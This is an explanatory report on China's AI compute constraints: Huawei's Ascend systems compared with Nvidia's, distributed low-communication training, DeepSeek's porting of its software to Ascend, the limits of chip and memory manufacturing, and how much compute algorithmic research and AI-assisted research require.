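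CloudMatrix 384 is based on a system that Huawei launched in March 2025. Twelve racks each hold 32 Ascend 910C chips, and four more racks hold switches. *StrataCL* (2026) describes two levels of switches, one connecting the eight chips in each server and the other connecting the servers. A unit of 320 chips, the smallest DeepSeek used to generate text with V3, would fit inside one CloudMatrix 384, so all traffic between experts would stay on the fast links.

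*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), compares the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Huawei's arithmetic speed in the table is the company's own claim. Its memory figures are calculated from the 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s per chip given in *StrataCL*, and its power figure comes from Heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Nvidia's memory and power figures are calculated from the SemiAnalysis ratios.

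| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3× |
| 16-bit speed, dense (PFLOPS, or thousand TFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7× |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | about 14 | 3.6× |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | about 585 | 2.1× |
| Power (kW) | 560 | about 137 | 4.1× |
| 16-bit speed per watt (TFLOPS) | 0.54 | about 1.3 | 0.4× |

Each 910C has about 31% of the arithmetic speed of one of Nvidia's chips, but Huawei more than makes up for this by using over five times as many. Each operation takes about 2.5 times as much energy as on Nvidia's system. TrendForce reports a factor of 2.3, which would fit if the Nvidia rack used about 146 kW.

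Much of the complexity comes from the number of chips. Using weaker chips means filling more cabinets, and Huawei executive Xu (2025) says in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that copper cables can connect at most two cabinets. Huawei therefore has to use optical links, which need a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 transceivers in one system. In 2022 Nvidia announced a 256-chip H100 system with optical links, but didn't put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

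The same report argues that China is short of chips, not power, and that since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. Electricity costs support this view. The 25-day run on a thousand H100s needs a peak speed of 990 PFLOPS, which would take 3.3 CloudMatrix systems or 5.5 Nvidia racks. At equal utilisation, the Huawei systems would use about 660 MWh more than the Nvidia racks. The extra electricity would cost $66,000 at an assumed 10 cents per kWh, while renting the H100s at $2 an hour would cost $1.2 million.

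The comparison looks worse for Huawei with shorter number formats. Xu lists 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which V3 used in training, as new in the Ascend 950, the 910C's successor. If 8-bit numbers double the speed of Nvidia's rack, as they do on the H100, the rack would reach 360 PFLOPS and overtake CloudMatrix 384. For 4-bit numbers, Heise quotes 1,440 PFLOPS from Nvidia's datasheet, eight times the 16-bit figure. Halving the format twice would normally only quadruple the speed, so the 4-bit figure probably assumes sparsity.

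Zhao and colleagues note that larger systems are also more likely to fail, because one failed chip or briefly interrupted link can stop a whole training job. Xu claims that Huawei has made its optical connections 100 times more reliable. The company redesigned the optical parts and interconnect chips and built fault protection into every layer of the communication protocol, including detection on a scale of 100 nanoseconds.

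Huawei plans to build much larger systems of this kind. In September 2025, Xu announced the Atlas 950, due at the end of 2026, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips in 160 cabinets. He said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's next system, the NVL144, and 6.7 times its computing power. By these figures, each Ascend chip has about 12% of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. That is well below the 910C's 31%, although the older comparison is for 16-bit numbers and the newer one appears to be for 8-bit numbers.

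The systems Huawei has shown since then are smaller. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* still gives 8,192 chips as the maximum, but Zhang, Li and Zheng's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026) reports that the version prepared for a Shanghai conference in July 2026 had 1,024. For the next generation, the Ascend 960, Huawei planned in 2025 a system of 15,488 chips and 30,000 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports 4,096 chips and 8,000 PFLOPS. The speed per chip is as planned, so the system is slower only because it has fewer chips. A shortage of chips, trouble with the links or customers who don't need such large units could each explain the smaller sizes.

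Huawei also claims to have cut the power that optical links use. In the Ascend 960 system, 5,500 new optical units replace 40,000 conventional modules and save over 550 kW, about as much as a whole CloudMatrix 384 consumes.

Fast links can make up for weak chips but not for a shortage of them. CloudMatrix 384 needs over five times as many chips as the Nvidia rack, so the approach depends on how many Huawei can produce. At the conference TechNode covered in September 2026, Huawei said customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C supernodes, up from about 300 a year earlier. If all were full-sized and reached the claimed speed, their combined peak performance would equal that of about 300,000 H100s. But they belong to many customers in different places, so no ordinary training run could use them together.

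### Training with few exchanges

Low-communication training tries to make such runs possible. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Each site starts with the same model and trains it independently for several hundred steps on its own share of the text, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then continues from the updated model.

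In the 7-billion-parameter example, 500 steps take 869 seconds. One exchange over a 1-gigabit connection adds 224 seconds, so the chips are idle 20% of the time instead of 99%. If the sites send the changes in 4 bits instead of 16, the exchange takes 56 seconds and the idle time falls to 6%.

In the DeepMind experiments, training eight copies this way worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, even though the copies drifted apart for so long. The largest model, however, had only 400 million parameters. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) showed similar quality in models with billions of parameters. Its method exchanges one part of the model at a time, using 4 bits per number, while training continues. *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that using more copies made the result worse, but less so for larger models.

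The start-up Prime Intellect tested the approach over the public internet in 2024 by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with up to 14 servers on three continents. The servers trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges. An exchange took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, which kept the chips busy 96% of the time, and 469 seconds when they were spread around the world, which kept them busy 83% of the time. These percentages account only for time lost to exchanges, not for any reduction in how much the model learns per token.

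A larger run followed in 2026. The report on Covenant-72B describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and about 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B, which is a seventh of the compute used for V3.

Memory limits who can take part, because in basic DiLoCo every site holds the whole model. Training needs 8 bytes per parameter, so a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 576 GB, most of the memory in a server with eight H100s. A model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need about 160 H100s at each site. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because many machines can generate answers independently and send back only text. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way in 2025.

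In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20× a year, compared with about 5× at the frontier. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five years, but they would need far more hardware than volunteers and small companies have provided so far.

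A large company can instead connect its own sites with dedicated fibre, which is fast enough for ordinary training with frequent data exchanges. In another 2025 study, Epoch AI found that a 10-gigawatt training run across sites spread over thousands of kilometres was technically feasible, though Epoch expected companies to build larger single sites first. Spreading a run out would make it harder for a government to notice, but the developer would still need as many chips as on a single site, or slightly more.

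## Moving to other chips and the limits of manufacturing

A developer that can't get enough Nvidia chips can buy from another maker. For Chinese companies the main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series, whose newest generation in commercial use is the Ascend 950. A trained model is a file of numbers that any machine with enough memory can hold, but most of the software for training and running models is written for Nvidia's chips.

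### The software between a model and its chip

Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the calculation into operations like matrix multiplication. For each operation, the chip needs a kernel, a small program that controls the arithmetic and fetches the data. Libraries collect well-tuned kernels, and a compiler translates them into the chip's instructions. Other tools find errors or show which parts of a program are slow.

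CUDA is Nvidia's software platform, and Huawei's counterpart is CANN. Code written directly in CUDA doesn't run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so a developer who switches to them has to find or write a replacement for each CUDA kernel.

A kernel translated directly for another chip may run slowly because the chips work differently. According to Lockwood's *ascend 910*, the Ascend 950 reads memory in units of 128 bytes, down from 512 in earlier designs. A kernel that collects scattered entries of 128 bytes would waste three-quarters of the older chips' bandwidth. Programmers also have to check the results, since chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Small errors that hardly affect one answer can build up over a long training run.

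Inference is easier to move to other chips than training is. It needs only the forward calculation, and if a server fails, the company can send the request to another. Training also needs kernels for calculating the corrections to the parameters, and thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

The quality of the tools matters as well. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* cites a Huawei researcher's complaint that CANN makes Ascend chips difficult to use and unstable. It also cites a report by Epoch AI that Huawei sends engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them port their training code. A small company probably can't expect as much help.

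### TileLang and DeepSeek's tools for Ascend

TileLang, an open-source programming language published in January 2025, reduces the work of porting. The programmer describes how to process tiles, which are rectangular blocks of a matrix, and the compiler handles most of the details for each chip.

TileLang's *Tile Language* includes a short kernel that multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices and replaces negative results with zero. The kernel divides the result into 64 tiles of 128 × 128. For each tile, the chip takes 32 steps, each time loading one block from each input matrix into fast memory, multiplying the two blocks and adding the product to a running total. The compiler arranges for the next blocks to load during the current multiplication. The kernel doesn't name a chip, so in principle the same code can run on different makers' hardware. But the best tile size depends on the chip's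 fast memory, so a ported kernel may need new tuning.

TileLang has supported the Ascend 950 directly since 30 September 2026, while older Ascend chips need separate adapters. It still requires Huawei's CANN software and replaces only the part in which programmers would otherwise write kernels. Adapters also exist for chips from other Chinese makers, including MetaX, Moore Threads and Hygon, so a developer who uses TileLang depends less on both Nvidia and Huawei.

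On the same day, DeepSeek released a set of Ascend tools developed with Huawei's help. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* describes the two new libraries. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek 开源面向华为昇腾算力平台的基础设施组件，与英伟达平台一一对应* lists the others, which are Ascend versions of existing tools. Another release followed in December.

| Software | What it does | Ascend release |
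|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM-Ascend | Multiplies matrices in 16, 8 or 4 bits | September, new |
| DeepEP-Ascend | Sends tokens to experts on other chips and combines the results | September, new |
| FlashMLA | Calculates sparse attention | September, update |
| TileKernels | Handles vector calculations and memory access | September, update |
| DeepSelect | Selects data quickly | September, update |
| DeepInfer | Runs finished models | December |

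DeepSeek says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. DeepGEMM-Ascend keeps the package name and function calls of the Nvidia version, so programs that use the library should need few changes.

According to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026), DeepSeek claims that the library reaches 99.8% of the Ascend 950DT's theoretical speed for some 16-bit matrix multiplications, which leaves little room for improvement in those cases. But a whole training run also includes attention, communication and waiting, and DeepSeek-V3's training used only 33% to 39% of its Nvidia chips' peak speed. TechRadar reports that the published tests ran on a proof-of-concept hardware kit that isn't publicly available, so they are hard for outsiders to repeat.

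Both new libraries also have a small audience so far because they require an Ascend 950. When TechRadar checked, 515 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked DeepGEMM-Ascend, compared with 8,522 for the Nvidia version.

### Serving users on Ascend chips

Huawei has supported inference with DeepSeek's models for some time. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) reports that an experimental version of V3.2 had Ascend support on its release day in September 2025. Outsiders lacked data from a large live service.

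DeepSeek published such data on 1 December 2026, together with the Ascend code for DeepInfer, the software behind its own service. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that DeepInfer runs on both Nvidia and Ascend 950 chips. According to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, a full online service also needs components that the release doesn't include, such as a KV cache system and software that balances load between servers.

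The measurements cover V4.1-Flash during that afternoon's peak hours, with an average input of about 98,000 tokens. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* gives the figures for the Ascend 950DT and for a rival chip that DeepSeek didn't name.

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival | Ascend relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token (ms) | 277 | 205 | 1.35× |
| Speed of each answer (tokens per second) | 138 | 239 | 0.58× |
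| Revenue per chip per hour (yuan) | 118 | 318 | 0.37× |

DeepSeek calculated both revenue figures from the same off-peak prices, so they show roughly how much work each chip does. On this measure, 2.7 Ascend chips do the work of one rival chip.

HK01 reports that many in the industry think the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. If they are right, the Ascend did better than its arithmetic speed suggests. Lockwood gives 547 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic for the fastest 950DT, about 22% of the speed of one chip in the GB200 rack. The 950DT's memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s is about half that of the Nvidia chip. Producing text depends heavily on bandwidth, so a result of 37% is plausible.

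The type of request also helped the Ascend, because on average 97.2% of the input was already cached from earlier requests, leaving only about 2,700 new tokens to process per request. Requests with mostly new text would need more arithmetic, and the Ascend might fall further behind.

DeepSeek's data are good evidence that Ascend chips can serve many users at an acceptable speed, though nobody outside the company has audited them. The data don't show which chip is cheaper. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek didn't disclose purchase prices or energy and maintenance costs.

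### Training on Ascend chips

Huawei has reported large training runs on its own Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips at over 50% utilisation. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the compute for V3. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% utilisation for a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips, somewhat below V3's utilisation on Nvidia hardware. Because Huawei could design these models around its chips and fix problems in both, the papers show less about how an outside developer would fare.

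In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, and the release was delayed.

The evidence from 2026 is more favourable but still limited. Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training, but didn't say how large a part. In June, a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the details to the Shenzhen government, which said the team had adjusted all of the model's parameters.

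However, post-training can be a tiny part of the work. It took only about 0.2% of the chip hours in the V3 run. Feng (2026) covers the same project in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* and concludes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but are struggling with training.

DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, would be a much stronger test, but everything known about its training comes from unnamed sources. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek开源面向华为昇腾平台基础设施组件* repeats a September report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that the company would prioritize Huawei's chips for training and that the effort had to succeed. DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia for training then and expected a batch of Huawei training chips in late 2026 or early 2027.

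Later reports disagree about how far the work has got. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's account of a plan, based on several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, also describes the training as still to come. But a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried in November 2026 says DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. Early test runs could explain the difference. DeepSeek has confirmed neither version, and a plan or an unfinished run doesn't prove the chips can complete the training.

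If the software works, the number of chips becomes the main problem. Liang Wenfeng estimated in May 2026 that training a top model might take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or about 200,000 Ascend 950s.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far below demand, according to the Wall Street Journal report. Liang Wenfeng estimates that one top training run would occupy more than a quarter of them. If all were the fastest 950DTs, their combined 16-bit speed would equal that of about 410,000 H100s. The real total is probably lower, because Huawei also sells slower versions. Many of the chips are in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the United States.

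Better software can get more computation out of these chips. Raising utilisation from 30% to 40% would add as much computation as 250,000 more chips, though the chips' peak speed limits such gains.

Nvidia's chips are also improving. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* compares the 950DT with Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, which has twice the memory and about five times the bandwidth. Rubin is also about 18 to 25 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei will therefore need more chips to match each new Nvidia chip unless its own designs improve as quickly.

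Huawei relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, for its processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SMIC made the 910C's dies with a 7-nanometre-class process, the same class that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had used for the first Ascend 910 in 2019. SMIC has since fitted more transistors into the same area, but a teardown of a Huawei phone processor still showed a significant gap in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

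*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC is China's only 7-nanometre-class contract manufacturer. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity, including older processes, and was raising prices. Huawei also has to share SMIC's advanced capacity with other companies. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint for China than chip design.

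Forecasts of growth in China's advanced chip output vary. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts the country's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers in February, probably per month. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a manufacturer cuts many dies. According to unnamed sources, the target was to reach 100,000 within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. A more recent analysis in the Hindustan Times describes SMIC's expansion as slow, largely because the company has trouble getting advanced chipmaking tools.

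The same analysis cites a forecast by the bank UBS that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Their share could rise that much without any increase in production. If domestic companies keep supplying 40 chips while imports fall from 60 to about 4, the domestic share rises from 40% to about 90%.

### Memory as a second limit

An AI chip also needs HBM. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. According to the Hindustan Times analysis, only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable.

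Because HBM is stacked, a fault in one layer can make the whole stack unusable. Suppose a stack has eight layers and all of them must work. If each layer has an 82% chance of working, only 0.82⁸, or about 20%, of the stacks are usable. At 95% per layer, the share rises to 66%. Modest improvements in manufacturing could therefore more than triple the supply of memory without a new factory, though it is unclear how soon CXMT will achieve them.

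Processor dies and memory can't replace each other. Each 950DT contains two AI dies and, in its larger version, 144 GB of memory, so the number of finished chips can't exceed this limit:

chips = the smaller of (AI dies ÷ 2) and (memory in GB ÷ 144)

This is an elasticity of substitution of zero. If SMIC made five times as many dies and the memory supply stayed the same, Huawei couldn't make five times as many chips unless it had spare memory. Designers can change the proportions somewhat. According to Lockwood, Huawei also lists a 950DT with 96 GB, which would allow 50% more chips from the same memory, though each would hold less of a model. It also lists the 950PR, which uses a different type of memory that is slower to read.

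### Moving budgets to domestic chips

After the US restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in November 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began to move part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in early December. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving as much as half of that budget. The information comes from unnamed sources, and the companies hadn't settled on final amounts.

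Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion. A CloudMatrix 384 system costs $8.2 million, according to Lockwood, so the money would buy about 270 systems with 105,000 of the older 910C chips. That number equals 14% of Huawei's planned 2026 output of its latest chip. Tencent may buy some of its chips from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, and Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on chips of their own design. But designers that need advanced manufacturing have few suppliers to choose from. The new US rules also make it harder for them to use TSMC and Samsung, so more of them depend on SMIC.

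Reuters' sources say that domestic production can't meet demand. They also expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the US rule, "It sets everyone back in China."

A single company can replace each Nvidia chip with roughly three or four Ascend chips, as long as it can buy them and its software works on them. China as a whole can do this only until its factories reach full output. After that, each Ascend chip that goes to Tencent is one that another company can't have, and higher spending mainly raises prices. DeepSeek already has to divide limited computing capacity among its own projects. The Wall Street Journal's sources say it has restricted its chatbot since mid-November, including the length of documents it accepts, to free capacity for training.

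The limit will rise as SMIC expands and CXMT's yields improve, but that is likely to take years, while a laboratory can adopt a better kernel in weeks. Until then, Chinese developers that have already tuned their software can make further gains mainly through algorithms and data that reduce the number of operations needed.

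## How much compute algorithmic research needs

Finding a method that saves compute also takes compute. To test an idea, researchers usually train one model with it and one without it, often at several sizes, and most ideas fail. If a laboratory tests a hundred ideas, each with 1% of the compute of its final training run, the tests use as much compute as the final run. Retesting the ten best ideas with 10% each uses that much again. A chip shortage could therefore also slow the search for algorithms that would compensate for it.

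### What published innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations. He chose methods that Meta or DeepSeek had built into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the three earlier models they developed from. For each method, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning the combined peak speed of the chips. The table gives six examples, and its last column converts the operations into time on a single H100 at 40% utilisation.

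| Innovation | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOPS) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 6 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Model design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 28 hours |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Not given | 12 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps intermediate values in range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 4 days |
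| ZeRO (2020) | Divides training memory among chips | Negligible | 50,000 | – |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 18 days |

Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, took a negligible number of operations. These methods carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can measure the time or memory saved in a few training steps and don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns as well. But researchers still have to test a method for large clusters on a large cluster, if only briefly, and ZeRO used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

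Among the other innovations, the number of operations grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year (1.44× to 2.76×). Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more on each innovation.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under a cap on compute. A cap at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He thinks these figures overstate the effect, because researchers under a cap could do smaller experiments or run their chips for longer. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations in a month, 13 times the total for FlashAttention.

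Barnett infers that US-led export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for this research. His figures support the inference for most of the work he counted. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips that match H100s in arithmetic speed, 256 times the eight-chip cap.

The margin shrinks if the compute needed per innovation keeps growing. Barnett projects that the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or a month on about a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation. Ten such projects would use about as much compute as the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Barnett says that caps at 10²⁴ FLOP might slow progress, even though frontier developers used 10 to 100 times as much for training in 2025. A large Chinese laboratory could still run a few such projects at once, but they would compete for chips with its training runs and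 its users.

He also counts every innovation equally, however much compute it saves. The transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, needed little more compute than one modern chip can provide in a day. If the most valuable ideas tend to need that little compute, a cap that rules out half of all innovations would prevent much less than half of the progress.

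### Failed attempts and tests at scale

Barnett's totals include only the experiments in papers that introduced a successful method. They leave out failed attempts, preliminary work and most later tests in larger models. He therefore calls the totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since they could have managed with less. The catalogue also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

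Tests in larger models matter because the benefit of some methods depends on scale. Following DeepMind's 2022 advice on dividing compute between parameters and text, for example, saves almost no compute in small training runs, so a laboratory that could do only small runs would hardly have noticed the advice's value. Conversely, Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

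Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents shown to investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. They calculated the cost of the final training runs by dividing each model's estimated training compute by a realistic chip speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

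| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | Last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | Second half of 2024 and first half of 2025 |
| Spending on R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

The other spending covers synthetic data and models that the companies never released, as well as experiments. It also overstates the number of operations in experiments, because chips sit idle more often between short tests than during a long final run. The estimates have wide error bars. About 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from a single video model whose compute is uncertain, and without it the company's share would be about 12%.

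Even so, all three companies spent several times as much on other R&D compute as on the runs that produced their models. If DeepSeek divided its spending as Z.ai did, it would have spent about $40 million on other R&D compute for V3, in addition to the $5.6 million run.

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, since it can learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of existing models. MiniMax's higher share fits this. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of using more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. In a separate article, Epoch AI argues that borrowing from rivals probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three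 months for a new training run, and the rival would move further ahead in that time.

### Whether researchers can replace research compute

A laboratory with few chips can put more thought into each experiment. Its staff can discard weak ideas in advance, design smaller tests or stop a run early when the results are poor. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well this works by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, from 2014 to 2024.

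They assume that each company chooses the cheapest combination of the two inputs for the research it wants to do. The elasticity then follows from how the combination changes with prices:

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is their average wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity.

In this first version, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models:

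E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for smaller experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the full compute gives reliable answers, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

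The two versions give different results because training runs have grown rapidly, not because of random error. Even with the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu give for each estimate, a range of two standard errors stays above 1 in the first version and below 1 in the second. An example with growth rates close to recent trends shows the effect of growing training runs. Suppose that over two years a laboratory's research compute and training compute both rise 16-fold, its staff grows fourfold, wages stay the same and the price of an operation falls by a factor of 1.69.

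| | Operations | Frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Falls to 0.59 of its old level | Rises 9.5-fold |
| Units per employee | Rise fourfold | Fall to a quarter |
| Elasticity implied by the two changes | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Measured in operations, the laboratory appears to be readily replacing labour with compute, because each operation has become cheaper and it uses many more of them per employee. But a full-size experiment has become much more expensive, because it now takes 16 times as many operations. The laboratory runs as many of these experiments as before with more employees, so the number per employee has fallen, though by less than the price has risen. Measured in experiments, it is therefore replacing compute with labour, but only to a limited extent.

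The data don't show which version is right, partly because none of the four companies publishes its research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate starts from the same reported spending but combines research and training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. If research compute means everything except final training runs, OpenAI's was about nine times as large as its compute for those runs.

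In the first version, a wrong ratio does no harm if it stays constant, because it changes only the constant in the equation. The second version depends on the ratio much more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments never changes, apart from the factor x. The regression also holds training compute fixed, which fixes research compute too, so only the number of employees can vary. An elasticity near zero then means companies' headcounts hardly responded to relative prices. That is weak evidence about experiments, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

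Barnett's figures suggest that algorithmic research needs larger experiments as frontier models grow, but that the experiments don't have to grow as fast as the models. The compute used in published experiments grew 2.5× a year, while the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1× a year. If small experiments always sufficed, their compute wouldn't have to rise with the size of frontier models. But Barnett's data cover only the first paper on each method, and the compute used in later tests may have grown faster.

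Under the second version, a laboratory with few chips may also be able to keep pace with a larger rival in the search for better methods. If it has a tenth of the rival's research compute and trains models with a tenth of the compute, both can run the same number of experiments at the full size of their own models. However, the smaller laboratory learns what works at its own scale and could miss methods that work only in larger models.

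### What automated researchers would change

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These models add to a company's research labour, but they run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

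Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop can start a self-sustaining acceleration without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more algorithmic efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

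The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for software engineers was still unclear. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the effect, but they expect the benefit of each point to grow, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

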